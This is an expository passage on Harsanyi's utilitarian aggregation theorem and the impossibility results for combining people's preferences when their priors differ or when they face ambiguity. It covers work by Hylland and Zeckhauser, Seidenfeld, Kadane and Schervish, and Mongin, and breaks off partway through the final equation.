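# Harsanyi's utilitarian theorem when people hold different priors or face ambiguity

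## Harsanyi's theorem, subjective beliefs and ambiguity

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi published his aggregation theorem, which concerns how to combine many people's preferences into one ranking for society. He assumed that each person, and society too, ranks risky options by expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability, and that society's ranking follows its members' whenever they all agree. From these premises he derived that society's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Utilitarians had always added up people's good in this way, but *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) points out that Mill, Sidgwick and Hare took the adding for granted. Harsanyi derived it from premises that most economists already accepted.

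The theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Outside games with known odds, people often use different ones, for example when they disagree about whether a drug works, how far the sea will rise or which horse will win. Since 1979 economists, statisticians and philosophers have shown that Harsanyi's result fails when people's probabilities differ, and later that it can fail even when people share the same beliefs, if those beliefs are imprecise. Researchers still disagree about which premise to give up in response.

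### Risk, uncertainty and ambiguity

Mongin and Pivato's *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* contrasts playing roulette with betting on a horse race. Economists call roulette a case of "risk" because the game fixes the probabilities, and they call the horse race a case of "uncertainty" because no probabilities are given. These labels are standard in economics, though most people use "risk" to mean the chance of a loss.

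John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed the theory of expected utility for risk in 1944, and Leonard Savage extended it to uncertainty in 1954. Savage proved that a person whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if they assigned a probability to every state of the world, such as a particular horse winning a race. These probabilities are the person's prior. Two gamblers at the same roulette table share the same probabilities, but two gamblers at a racecourse usually have different priors, and both priors are consistent with Savage's axioms.

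Someone at the racecourse who knows nothing about the horses might have no single prior, and might regard several probability distributions as possible and decline to choose among them. Economists call this "ambiguity" because they already used "uncertainty" for Savage's case.

### The theorem under risk

A lottery p gives the outcomes x1, ..., xk with the probabilities p1, ..., pk. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that if a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy a few axioms, there is a utility function U such that the person ranks lotteries by

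U(p) = p1U(x1) + ... + pkU(xk).

The preferences must rank every pair of lotteries, without cycles or sudden jumps. They must also satisfy independence, which means that mixing the same third lottery into both sides of a comparison does not change which side is better. The utility numbers come from trade-offs between chances. Suppose Ann likes bananas most and coconuts least, and finds a strawberry as good as a lottery with a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut. Then her utility for the strawberry is 0.6 on a scale where a coconut is 0 and a banana is 1. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary.

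Harsanyi's other premise is a Pareto condition, which requires society to follow unanimous preferences. Economists use several versions of this condition, and the signs of the weights in the theorem depend on the version. Pivato sets out three versions in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*.

| Condition | What society must do | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | If everyone is indifferent between p and q, so is society | Any sign |
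| Semistrong Pareto | If everyone finds p at least as good as q, so does society | Zero or positive |
| Strong Pareto | The same, and if at least one person also strictly prefers p, society strictly prefers p | Positive |

If every person i has von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences with utility Ui, society has such preferences with utility W, and one of these conditions holds, then there are weights a1, ..., an of the matching sign and a constant b such that, for every lottery p,

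W(p) = a1U1(p) + ... + anUn(p) + b.

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, used the indifference version, which allows society to give a person's satisfaction negative weight. He proposed the stronger version in a footnote. A fourth condition, weak Pareto, applies only when everyone strictly prefers one option to another. Mongin shows in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* that if everyone strictly ranks at least one pair of options in the same order, weak Pareto implies the semistrong condition, so again no weight is negative.

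The weights are unique, up to a common factor, if for each person there are two lotteries between which only that person has a preference and everyone else is indifferent. Otherwise, they may not be unique. For example, if two people have identical tastes, any way of splitting a given total weight between them produces the same social ranking.

Why should the formula be a sum, and not a product or a minimum? Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give an argument that needs almost no algebra. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. Someone tosses a fair coin. In the first gamble, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Ann has a half chance of an apple either way, and Bob has a half chance of a strawberry either way.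 Both are therefore indifferent, and by Pareto indifference so is society. Writing Ann's fruit first and setting W(coconut, coconut) to zero, this means

W(apple, strawberry) = W(apple, coconut) + W(coconut, strawberry).

The first term on the right depends only on what Ann gets and the second only on what Bob gets, so the value of the joint outcome is a sum of one part for each person. An egalitarian might well prefer the first gamble, in which Ann and Bob do well or badly together, and will see the Pareto condition as the premise to reject. The argument also assumes that any fruit for Ann can be combined with any fruit for Bob. Harsanyi did not state this assumption, but later proofs do not need it.

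The example depends on beliefs about the coin as much as on tastes in fruit. If Bob thought heads more likely than tails, he would prefer the first gamble, and there would be no shared indifference for society to respect. Under risk this cannot happen, because the probabilities are part of the description of a lottery, so two people who disagreed about them would be considering different lotteries. Harsanyi did not need to state a common prior as a premise, since his framework did not allow people to have different priors.

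To see how the weights work, suppose Ann and Bob's town can build a pool, a library, or a hall with a little of both. Ann wants the pool most and the library least, and finds the hall as good as a 60% chance of the pool and a 40% chance of the library. Bob wants the library most and the pool least, and finds the hall as good as a 70% chance of the library and a 30% chance of the pool.

| | Pool | Hall | Library |
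|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's utility | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Bob's utility | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Society, weights 1 and 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Society, weights 2 and 1 | 2 | 1.9 | 1 |

With equal weights, society builds the hall. It builds the pool only if Ann's weight is more than 1.75 times Bob's, and the library only if Bob's weight is more than twice Ann's.

Pareto indifference places no restriction on society's utilities in this example, because Ann and Bob are never both indifferent between two different lotteries over these three outcomes. Any three utilities for society therefore fit the formula with some pair of weights. For example, if society's utility is 1 for the pool, 1 for the library and 0 for the hall, the formula holds with a weight of −10/3 on each person and a constant of 13/3. But Ann and Bob both prefer the hall to a coin toss between the pool and the library (0.6 and 0.7 against 0.5),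 while this society prefers the coin toss. Semistrong Pareto rules out such a ranking, and therefore the negative weights.

### What the weights and the sum mean

The weights depend on the scales. If Ann's utilities ran from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, her weight would have to fall to a tenth of its value for the social ranking to stay the same. "Equal weights" therefore has no meaning until someone decides how a unit of Ann's utility compares with a unit of Bob's. In the table above, the distance between best and worst counts equally for both, which is an ethical judgment that the theorem doesn't supply. Harsanyi, as quoted by Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, held that a person who satisfies the premises must act as if they made such comparisons, even when the facts are too few to support them. Different observers can then arrive at different weights.

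Amartya Sen had a more basic complaint. Classical utilitarians wanted to add up welfare, but von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities describe choices between lotteries. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin 2015) quotes Sen's remark that the theorem contains "no independent concept of individual utilities". Suppose that each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. Total utility is then about 4.5 if two people are at 5 each, and about 3.2 if one is at 10 and the other at 0, although total well-being is 10 in both cases. Maximising the sum of utilities would favour the worse off, so it would be a rival to utilitarianism.

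John Weymark formalized the objection in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005). He argues that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory is ordinal, whereas Harsanyi's conclusion needs cardinal utility, in which the size of a difference is meaningful. The axioms concern only the order of lotteries, which the cube of a utility function represents equally well. If one used cubes throughout, society's function would no longer be a plain sum.

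Fleurbaey and Mongin reply by starting from an observer who ranks riskless outcomes by the classical sum of welfare, and they suppose that this ranking extends to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's premises. They prove that, given some continuity and enough diversity among people, the welfare numbers must then be von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, so anyone who accepts Harsanyi's premises maximises a weighted version of the classical sum. The argument depends heavily on the supposition, and someone who believes in the square-root relation will deny that the classical ranking extends in that way. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, argues instead that before decision theory the word "well-being" referred to no exact quantity, so Harsanyi had nothing precise to confuse with utility.

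Sen and Weymark dispute what the weighted sum measures, but the answer matters little for the problem of differing priors. When priors differ, a weighted sum of people's expected utilities is generally not an expected utility, whatever those utilities measure.

### One prior for each person

We can describe disagreement about probabilities only if the options don't specify those probabilities. Savage's options are acts, which specify what happens in each state of the world but not how likely each state is. Most work on aggregation uses a version of this framework that Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann published in 1963, in which an act f gives, in each state s, a lottery f(s) over outcomes. For example, the winner of a horse race might determine which roulette wheel is spun. People may disagree about each horse's probability of winning, but they agree on the probabilities for each wheel.

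A constant act gives the same lottery in every state. Acts can also be mixed. In each state, the half-and-half mixture of acts f and g gives a 50% chance of f's lottery and a 50% chance of g's.

Mongin sets out the axioms. Preferences over acts satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, at least one outcome is strictly better than another, and the order of lotteries is the same whichever state occurs. This last requirement is state-independent utility. A person who satisfies all three ranks acts by subjective expected utility,

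U(f) = Σs ps u(f(s)),

where u describes the person's tastes and p = (p1, ..., pT), with one entry for each of the T states, is the prior.

Suppose nobody in the town knows whether the ground under the site is firm or marshy. If Ann finds the act "pool if firm, library if marshy" exactly as good as a lottery that gives the pool with probability 0.8 and otherwise the library, her prior for firm ground is 0.8. The act "pool if firm, hall if marshy" is then worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92 to her, while the constant act "hall in either case" is worth 0.6 whatever she believes about the ground. Her preferences among constant acts depend only on her tastes, so inferring her prior requires comparisons that involve acts that vary with the state.

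Inferring a prior from preferences in this way depends on assuming state-independent utility, and Mongin concedes that the usual choice of representation is to some extent question-begging. A prior of 1/2 on each state, with the same utilities in both, gives the same ranking of acts as a prior of 1/4 and 3/4 with utilities doubled in the first state and cut to two thirds in the second, so preferences alone cannot distinguish the two descriptions. Economists choose the one in which utility does not vary with the state. This seems harmless for pools and libraries, but much less so when the two states are "the agent lives" and "the agent dies", the standard example in the literature.

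The Pareto conditions carry over with "act" in place of "lottery". Economists then speak of the ex ante Pareto principle, since people compare the acts before anyone knows which state holds. If all members of society share one prior p, Harsanyi's formula carries over as well. Leaving out the constant, the weighted sum of their expected utilities is

Σs ps [a1u1(f(s)) + ... + anun(f(s))].

The common p factors out, leaving a utility function for society in the brackets. Society again maximises expected utility, using the members' shared prior and a weighted sum of their utility functions. If the priors differ, there is no common p to factor out.

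Part of Harsanyi's theorem holds even when people have different priors. A constant act gives the same lottery in every state, so beliefs about the states don't affect how people rank constant acts. If society respects unanimity on these acts, Harsanyi's theorem applies to them, and society's utility function is a weighted sum of individual utility functions however much people's beliefs differ. Any conflict must come from acts whose results vary with the state.

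### Ambiguity

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn example that challenges the idea that everyone has a single prior. The urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A person first chooses between winning $100 if a ball drawn at random is red and winning $100 if it is black. The person then chooses between winning on "red or yellow" and winning on "black or yellow". Many people choose red in the first case and "black or yellow" in the second, because they know that the chances of winning these bets are 30 in 90 and 60 in 90.

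No prior fits these choices. The first implies that red is more probable than black. The second implies that black or yellow is more probable than red or yellow, and therefore that black is more probable than red, since yellow is on both sides. The choices don't seem to be a mistake, because many people stand by them after seeing this argument.

The model that figures most in what follows is maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler axiomatised in 1989. A person has a set C of priors and ranks each act by its lowest expected utility over that set:

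V(f) = min over p in C of Σs ps u(f(s)).

For the urn, let C contain every distribution that gives red probability 1/3 and splits the other 2/3 between black and yellow. Let winning have utility 1 and losing 0. A bet on red is worth 1/3, and a bet on black is worth 0, because in the worst case there are no black balls. A bet on "black or yellow" is worth 2/3 under every prior in the set, while a bet on "red or yellow" is worth only 1/3, since there may be no yellow balls. These values match the choices Ellsberg described. If C contains just one prior, the model reduces to subjective expected utility.

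Maxmin preferences differ from Savage's in how they treat mixtures. For a person with a single prior, a mixture of two equally good acts is exactly as good as either one, a property called uncertainty neutrality. The urn shows how a person with a set of priors can lack this property. A bet on black and a bet on yellow are each worth 0 in this model. Letting a fair coin decide which of the two colours to bet on acts as a hedge, because the mixture wins with probability 1/3 under every prior in C. The mixture is therefore worth 1/3, which is strictly better than either bet alone.

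Two other models appear in the literature. Schmeidler's Choquet expected utility replaces the prior with a capacity ν, which assigns each event a number from 0 to 1. Larger events never get smaller numbers, but the numbers need not add up as probabilities do. If an act's possible utilities are u1 ≥ u2 ≥ ... ≥ uk, and Ej is the event that the act yields one of its j best results, the value of the act is

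V(f) = uk + (u1 − u2)ν(E1) + ... + (uk−1 − uk)ν(Ek−1).

For the urn, a capacity of 0 on black, 0 on yellow and 2/3 on "black or yellow" expresses the ambiguity. The smooth model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, puts weights μ(p) on the priors themselves and values an act at

V(f) = Σp μ(p) φ(Σs ps u(f(s))),

where φ is an increasing function. If φ is a straight line, this is subjective expected utility with the averaged prior. If φ curves downwards, as the square root does, the person dislikes acts whose expected utility varies from one prior to another, and with suitable weights on the priors the model also reproduces Ellsberg's choices.

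All three models rank every pair of acts. In Truman Bewley's more cautious model, a person prefers f to g only if f has the higher expected utility under every prior in a set, and has no preference between them when the ranking depends on the prior. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) reviews several recent aggregation results that start from incomplete preferences of this kind.

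Differing priors and ambiguity are separate problems that entered the literature at different times. Between 1979 and 1998, Hylland and Zeckhauser, then Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish, and then Mongin published impossibility results for people whose priors differ. Each person in those papers has one precise prior, so nobody faces ambiguity. According to the history in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015), ambiguity came in with a 2008 paper by Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud, who found that the impossibility extends to people who share the same beliefs if they are not neutral towards ambiguity.

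## Two people with different priors: the results of 1979 and 1989

Decision analysts had encountered the problem of differing priors before anyone proved a theorem about it. The usual example goes back to Howard Raiffa, who in 1968 described a neutral decision-maker consulting a panel of experts. In Metschl's two-person version, from *Agents in Discord*, Alice and Bob must choose between x and y, and the result depends on which of two states holds. Alice gives the first state a probability of 0.2, while Bob gives it 0.7.

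| | State 1 | State 2 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, x | 10 | 3 | 4.4 |
| Alice, y | 1 | 6 | 5.0 |
| Bob, x | 2 | 9 | 4.1 |
| Bob, y | 9 | 2 | 6.9 |
| Averages, x | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Averages, y | 5 | 4 | 4.45 |

Alice and Bob both prefer y. Alice expects the second state and Bob expects the first, and y suits each of them better in the state they expect. If society averages their probabilities (giving 0.45 for the first state) and their utilities, it prefers x. It would prefer x under any prior, because x has the higher average utility in both states.

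Metschl finds it unclear what view, other than Alice's or Bob's own, could justify choosing y. For a single pair of options, though, an uneven average can justify it. If Bob counts four times as much as Alice in both averages, society's probability for the first state is 0.6, and y scores 5.56 while x scores 5.28. But two theorems, from 1979 and 1989, rule out most ways of respecting every unanimous preference, whether by changing the weights or by using a more sophisticated rule.

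### Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem

In this literature a "Bayesian" is anyone who ranks acts by subjective expected utility. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, asked whether a group of Bayesians could have a procedure that turns their priors and tastes into one prior and one utility function for the group. They imposed these conditions:

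- The procedure works for every possible combination of individual priors and tastes (a "profile").
- The group's prior depends only on the individual priors, and its tastes depend only on the individual tastes.
- If everyone has the same prior, the group has it too.
- The group's choices respect the Pareto principle.

They proved that only a dictatorial rule for beliefs meets all four conditions, meaning that the same person's prior becomes the group's prior in every profile.

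Mongin's proof of a later theorem, in the Anscombe–Aumann framework, can be adapted to show why. Suppose two people have different tastes, but their utility functions are not exact opposites. Suppose also, for now, that these tastes stay fixed while the priors vary. The group's utility function u0 then stays fixed too, because the group's tastes depend only on individual tastes.

Harsanyi's theorem applies to acts as well as to lotteries, so the Pareto principle implies that the group's expected utility is a weighted sum of the two people's expected utilities, with weights a1 and a2. Setting all utilities to zero at some reference outcome removes the constant. On constant acts, where beliefs play no part, the formula becomes

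u0 = a1u1 + a2u2.

Now consider acts that give some lottery in state s and the reference outcome in every other state. Only the probability of s matters for these, so

p0(s)u0 = a1p1(s)u1 + a2p2(s)u2,

where p0(s), p1(s) and p2(s) are the probabilities that the group and the two people give to s. Multiplying the first equation by p0(s) and subtracting the second leaves

a1[p0(s) − p1(s)]u1 + a2[p0(s) − p2(s)]u2 = 0.

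Because the two people's tastes differ, there are two lotteries such that the first person prefers one to the other and the second is indifferent. Switching between these lotteries changes u1 but not u2, so the sum can stay at zero only if the number multiplying u1 is zero. The same reasoning applies to u2. Each person therefore either has zero weight or has the group's prior.

The weights can't both be zero, since the group would then be indifferent between all acts. They also can't both be positive when the two people's priors differ, since the group's prior would then have to equal both. Because tastes are aggregated separately from beliefs, the equation for constant acts determines the weights from tastes alone, so the weights stay the same whatever the two people believe. Exactly one person therefore has a positive weight, and the group adopts that person's prior in every profile. The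 group's belief rule takes no account of tastes, so the same person dictates beliefs when tastes change. The same argument works for more people, starting from tastes none of which is a combination of the others. This version doesn't use the condition about unanimous beliefs.

### What separate aggregation excludes

Separating beliefs from tastes guards against wishful thinking. A committee's forecast of sea-level rise, for example, should not depend on whether its members like living by the sea. The condition also prevents the group from giving extra weight to the tastes of people whose beliefs it finds more plausible, and from letting people's tastes determine whose beliefs it relies on. Nor can the group work directly from people's rankings of acts if this would make its prior depend on their tastes.

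The condition forces dictatorship even where compromise would be easy. Suppose everyone in a town shares a prior. Harsanyi's theorem then allows any weighted sum of their utilities. But a separate rule for tastes must give the same result as it would if the priors differed. In the version of the argument given here, the group must therefore copy one person's tastes, so long as no one's tastes are a combination of the others'. Similarly, if everyone shares the same tastes, averaging their priors would respect every unanimous preference, but a separate rule for beliefs must still copy one person's prior.

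A group could still keep the Pareto principle and give up separate aggregation, looking at each profile as a whole before settling on a compromise. Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem doesn't establish whether such a compromise exists.

### Dick and Jane

Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish took up this question in *On the Shared Preferences of Two Bayesian Decision-Makers* (1989). They started from two particular people, Dick and Jane, and asked which Bayesian rankings respect the preferences the two share, regardless of the procedure that produces the ranking.

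Dick and Jane agree on which of three rewards is worst and which is best, so both can set the utility of the worst to 0 and that of the best to 1. They disagree about the utility of the middle reward, r, and the probability of an event E.

| | Probability of E | Utility of r |
|---|---|---|
| Dick | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Jane | 0.3 | 0.4 |

A compromise must also rank the best reward above the worst, since Dick and Jane both do. It is therefore also a Bayesian preference, with some probability P for E and some utility U for r. Each possible compromise is a point (P, U) on a graph, with Dick at (0.1, 0.1) and Jane at (0.3, 0.4).

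Simple bets narrow down the candidates. Consider an act that gives the best reward if E occurs and the worst otherwise. Dick and Jane both rank it above a lottery with a 9% chance of the best reward and below one with a 31% chance. By weak Pareto the compromise must agree, so P lies between 0.09 and 0.31. Repeating the argument with chances ever closer to 10% and 30% shows that P must lie between 0.1 and 0.3. Similarly, comparing r with lotteries over the best and worst rewards shows that U must lie between 0.1 and 0.4.

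These limits form a box with Dick and Jane at opposite corners. The box contains many possible compromises, including the average (0.2, 0.25) at its centre. But each of these bets tests only beliefs or only tastes, whereas most acts involve both.

A second family of acts tests them together. In the following pair, each act gives the worst reward whenever it doesn't give the one named.

| | If E occurs | If E does not occur |
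|---|---|---|
| Act f | 80% chance of r | 3.5% chance of the best reward |
| Act g | 21.5% chance of the best reward | 20% chance of r |

A person with probability P and utility U values f at 0.8PU + 0.035(1 − P) and g at 0.215P + 0.2(1 − P)U. Subtracting the second from the first and rearranging gives

value of f − value of g = (P − 0.2)(U − 0.25) − 0.015.

For Dick the product is (−0.1) × (−0.15) = 0.015, and for Jane it is 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015. Both are therefore exactly indifferent between f and g. If f gains even a tiny extra chance of the best reward, both strictly prefer f, and if g gains one instead, both strictly prefer g. The compromise has to follow them in each case, however small the extra chance. It can do so only if it is indifferent too, so it must lie on the curve

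(P − 0.2)(U − 0.25) = 0.015,

which is a hyperbola.

Inside the box, P differs from 0.2 by at most 0.1, and U differs from 0.25 by at most 0.15. The product of these differences can reach 0.015 only if both are as large as the box allows and have the same sign. This happens only at (0.1, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.4), the points that represent Dick and Jane.

| Candidate | P | U | Value of f | Value of g |
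|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dick | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0395 | 0.0395 |
| Jane | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1205 | 0.1205 |
| The average | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.0680 | 0.0830 |
| Dick's prior, Jane's tastes | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0635 | 0.0935 |
| Jane's prior, Dick's tastes | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0485 | 0.0785 |

Suppose the chance of the best reward under f rises by one percentage point in both states, so that all the values of f rise by 0.01. Dick and Jane both strictly prefer the improved f, but averaging still ranks g higher, by 0.083 to 0.078. The last two rows of the table show a common approach to public decisions, in which experts supply the beliefs and citizens supply the values. Here it does worse than averaging, since the gap in favour of g is twice as large.

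### The theorem

Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish extended the example to any two Bayesians who differ in both their priors and their tastes and who rank at least one pair of lotteries in the same strict order. The only Bayesian compromises that satisfy weak Pareto are the two autocratic solutions, which copy one person's prior and tastes in full, and no Bayesian compromise satisfies strong Pareto.

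Even the autocratic solutions fail under strong Pareto. Dick is indifferent between r and a 10% chance of the best reward, while Jane strictly prefers r. Strong Pareto therefore requires society to strictly prefer r, but society would be indifferent if it copied Dick's preferences. Society can't copy Jane's preferences either, because she is indifferent between r and a 40% chance of the best reward, while Dick strictly prefers the 40% chance. If society followed Dick and let Jane break his ties, it would satisfy strong Pareto, but its ranking would have sudden jumps because Jane's preferences would count only when Dick was indifferent. No expected-utility formula produces such a ranking.

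Mongin's version of the result for two people also covers Pareto indifference, the weakest of the conditions in Harsanyi's theorem. Besides the autocratic solutions, this condition allows only their reversals, which nobody would want. In a reversal, society has one person's prior but ranks every act in the opposite order to that person.

The theorem assumes that utility does not depend on the state. In *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (1991), Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane dropped this assumption and still found that a compromise exists only under very restrictive conditions.

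The objection that nobody will ever offer Dick and Jane acts as contrived as f and g has some force. A group that will only ever face a short, fixed list of options may find a compromise that respects every agreement on the list, just as an uneven average respected Alice and Bob's preference for y. But a group that adopts a prior and a utility function has ranked all acts, including ones that come up later. If it chose them by checking a particular list, it may have to revise its beliefs or tastes when someone adds an option, even though nobody has learned anything new about the world.

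### Why small differences do not help

One might expect people who nearly agree to find a compromise more easily, but the theorem applies to them as well. Let d be the difference between Jane's prior for E and Dick's, and let e be the difference between her utility for r and his. The general form of the curve is

(P − average prior)(U − average utility) = de/4.

Within the box, P is at most d/2 from the average and U is at most e/2 from it, so the product can reach de/4 only at the two corners that represent Dick and Jane. The box and the curve shrink together as the two come closer, so a compromise between them is possible only if d or e is exactly zero. If they share a prior, society can use it with any utility between theirs, which is Harsanyi's case. If they share their tastes, society can use any prior between theirs.

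The violations of the Pareto principle do become smaller, however, as Dick's and Jane's priors and utilities get closer. Suppose society uses the average of their priors and utilities. With these three rewards and this one event, it can overturn a shared preference only if the expected-utility advantages that Dick and Jane see in their preferred act average less than de/2. This bound is 0.03 in the original example, on a scale from 0 to 1. If their priors were 0.200 and 0.201 and their utilities for r were 0.250 and 0.251, the bound would be less than one part in a million.

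This makes the theorem matter less in practice for people who nearly agree. It makes little difference for people who disagree sharply about both climate forecasts and the value of a coastline, because d and e are then both large.

### Opposed tastes

The theorem requires that the two people rank some pair of lotteries in the same strict order. Dick and Jane do, because both prefer the best reward to the worst. When two people's tastes differ, the condition fails only if one person's utility function is the reverse of the other's. In every other case, there is one pair of lotteries between which only Dick has a preference, and another between which only Jane does. Both then prefer a coin toss between his preferred lottery and hers to a coin toss between the other two. Mongin calls it a "rather curious consequence" that enough diversity of tastes guarantees some agreement.

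To see why the condition is needed, suppose that two players compete for one prize and each cares only about winning it. The first gives event E a probability of 0.6, and the second gives it 0.4. They rank lotteries over who gets the prize in opposite orders, because raising one player's chance of winning lowers the other's. Yet both prefer the act that gives the prize to the first player if E occurs and to the second otherwise over a fair coin toss, because each believes that this act gives them a 0.6 chance of winning.

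Consider a society that wants the first player to win and gives E a probability of 0.8. Up to a constant, its expected utility is twice the first player's plus the second player's, since the weight on E is 2 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8 and the weight on its not occurring is 2 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2. Because this sum gives both players positive weight, the society satisfies even strong Pareto. It does not copy either player's prior, so it is not an autocratic solution. But it is hardly a fair compromise, because it fully adopts the first player's preference about who wins and is more confident of E than either player.

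Kadane studied the extreme case in *Opposition of Interest in Subjective Bayesian Theory* (1985), where two people have diametrically opposed interests, meaning that one prefers f to g exactly when the other prefers g to f. Kadane showed that if each has a single prior and a single utility function, they must assign the same probability to every event and have utilities that can be scaled to sum to zero. The two players above do not meet this definition, because their priors differ and there are acts f and g such that both strictly prefer f to g. If they shared a prior, there would be no such acts. Weak Pareto would then require nothing, and any Bayesian ranking would satisfy it, whatever its probabilities and utilities.

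### How the two results differ

Later authors often cite the two theorems together, although the theorems rule out different things. For example, *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) lists both among its sources for the claim that utilitarian rules satisfy the Pareto principle only when people share a prior.

Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem shows that any procedure that aggregates beliefs and tastes separately, and has no dictator for beliefs, fails for at least one profile. The theorem does not identify that profile in advance, and the procedure might work well for many others. A group could hope never to encounter a bad profile, or it could give up separate aggregation.

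Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish proved that when two people differ in both beliefs and tastes, and their tastes are not exact opposites, every compromise fails except a copy of one of them. Even a procedure that considers beliefs and tastes together can therefore only choose which person to copy for such a pair. It might copy Dick in one profile and Jane in another, which separate aggregation forbids, and it can still use a weighted sum of utilities when the priors agree.

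For two people, the 1989 theorem therefore explains much of the 1979 one. Whenever they differ in both beliefs and values, the group must copy one of them, and separate aggregation then requires it to copy the same one each time. But the 1989 theorem covers only pairs, while Hylland and Zeckhauser's covers groups of any size.

Peter Hammond reached a related result in welfare economics in *Ex-Ante and Ex-Post Welfare Optimality under Uncertainty* (1981). He compared two ways for society to judge a policy whose results are uncertain. The first starts from the expected utility that each person assigns to the policy. The second judges how good the outcome would be for everyone in each state, then averages over the states. Hammond found that the two methods agree in general only under narrow conditions, which include shared probabilities and a social evaluation that is a weighted sum of utilities.

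Kadane returned to the subject 25 years after the Dick and Jane paper. In *Toward Rational Social Decisions*, Kadane and MacEachern (2014) concluded that attempts to extend Bayesian decision theory to more than one decision-maker had generally failed. They turned instead to Bayesians who act one after another, each knowing that later decisions by others will matter to them. Such a sequence can sometimes be modelled as a single Bayesian. For larger groups that must decide together, differences in both priors and tastes are no longer enough to rule out a compromise, and Mongin worked out what condition is needed instead.

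## Mongin's theorems: any number of people, and utility that depends on the state

Two Bayesians who differ in both priors and tastes have no compromise unless their tastes are exact opposites, but three people who all differ from one another in both respects sometimes do. Philippe Mongin, a French economist and philosopher, worked out when a compromise exists. He proved his theorem in Savage's framework in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995). Three years later, in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, he gave a shorter proof in the Anscombe–Aumann framework and asked whether the problem remains when utility depends on the state.

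Mongin's example is an insurer who consults a panel of experts before launching a new kind of policy. The insurer doesn't know how to elicit the experts' probabilities, and can only ask them to rank versions of the policy and then combine their rankings into one. Mongin takes the experts' priors and tastes as given and looks for every Bayesian ranking that respects their unanimous preferences, so he doesn't need Hylland and Zeckhauser's assumption that a procedure handles beliefs and tastes separately in every possible profile. Baccelli and Pivato (2020), in *Philippe Mongin (1950-2020)*, point out that the theorem also casts doubt on the common practice in economics of judging institutions such as financial markets by the ex ante Pareto principle.

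### One equation for every case

The proof starts from Pareto indifference, which implies that society's expected utility is a weighted sum of individual expected utilities:

U0 = a1U1 + ... + anUn + b.

In the Anscombe–Aumann framework this is Harsanyi's theorem applied to acts, which can be mixed like lotteries. Savage's framework has no lotteries, so Mongin built the mixtures from events. One of Savage's axioms, P6, implies that a person can divide the states into as many equally likely events as they wish. People with different priors will disagree about most such divisions but not all. A theorem of Lyapunov implies that there is always an event to which everyone gives a probability of exactly one half, which can serve as a fair coin, and the same holds for any other fraction. Hayashi uses this theorem for a related purpose in *What Should Society Maximise Under Uncertainty?*

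From here the algebra is nearly the same in both frameworks, and it extends the two-person proof of Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem given above. With utilities set to zero at a reference outcome, constant acts give

u0 = a1u1 + ... + anun.

Acts that depart from the reference outcome only in state s give

p0(s)u0 = a1p1(s)u1 + ... + anpn(s)un.

Combining the two, as before, leaves

a1[p0(s) − p1(s)]u1 + ... + an[p0(s) − pn(s)]un = 0

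for every state and every lottery. This one equation covers Harsanyi's theorem, linear pooling and the impossibility, depending on how people differ.

If everyone has the same prior, society can adopt it. Every bracket is then zero, so the equation holds for any weights, and society maximises Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities.

If instead everyone has the same tastes, the common utility function factors out. The brackets no longer have to be zero one by one, as long as their weighted sum is. Solving for society's prior gives

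p0 = (a1p1 + ... + anpn)/(a1 + ... + an),

which is linear pooling, a standard way for statisticians to combine expert forecasts.

Now suppose that tastes are independent, meaning that nobody's utility function is a weighted combination of the others' plus a constant. Then the terms of the equation can't offset each other, so each must be zero. For every person i, either ai = 0 or pi = p0, so society must give no weight to anyone whose prior differs from its own.

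Independent priors lead to a similar conclusion about tastes. Mongin shows that society's prior must in this case be a combination p0 = c1p1 + ... + cnpn, with coefficients that sum to 1. Putting this into the equation for a single state gives

(c1u0 − a1u1)p1 + ... + (cnu0 − anun)pn = 0.

If no prior is a combination of the others, each term must again be zero. Everyone with a non-zero weight therefore has either society's tastes or their exact reverse.

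The equation also explains why averaging fails. Mongin (1993), in the working-paper version of *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, showed that if a solution exists, society's prior must be a weighted combination of individual priors and its utility function a weighted combination of individual utility functions. This sounds like good news for anyone who wants to average both. But suppose Ann and Bob count equally in both averages. Society then evaluates acts with the product

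p0u0 = ¼(p1u1 + p2u2 + p1u2 + p2u1).

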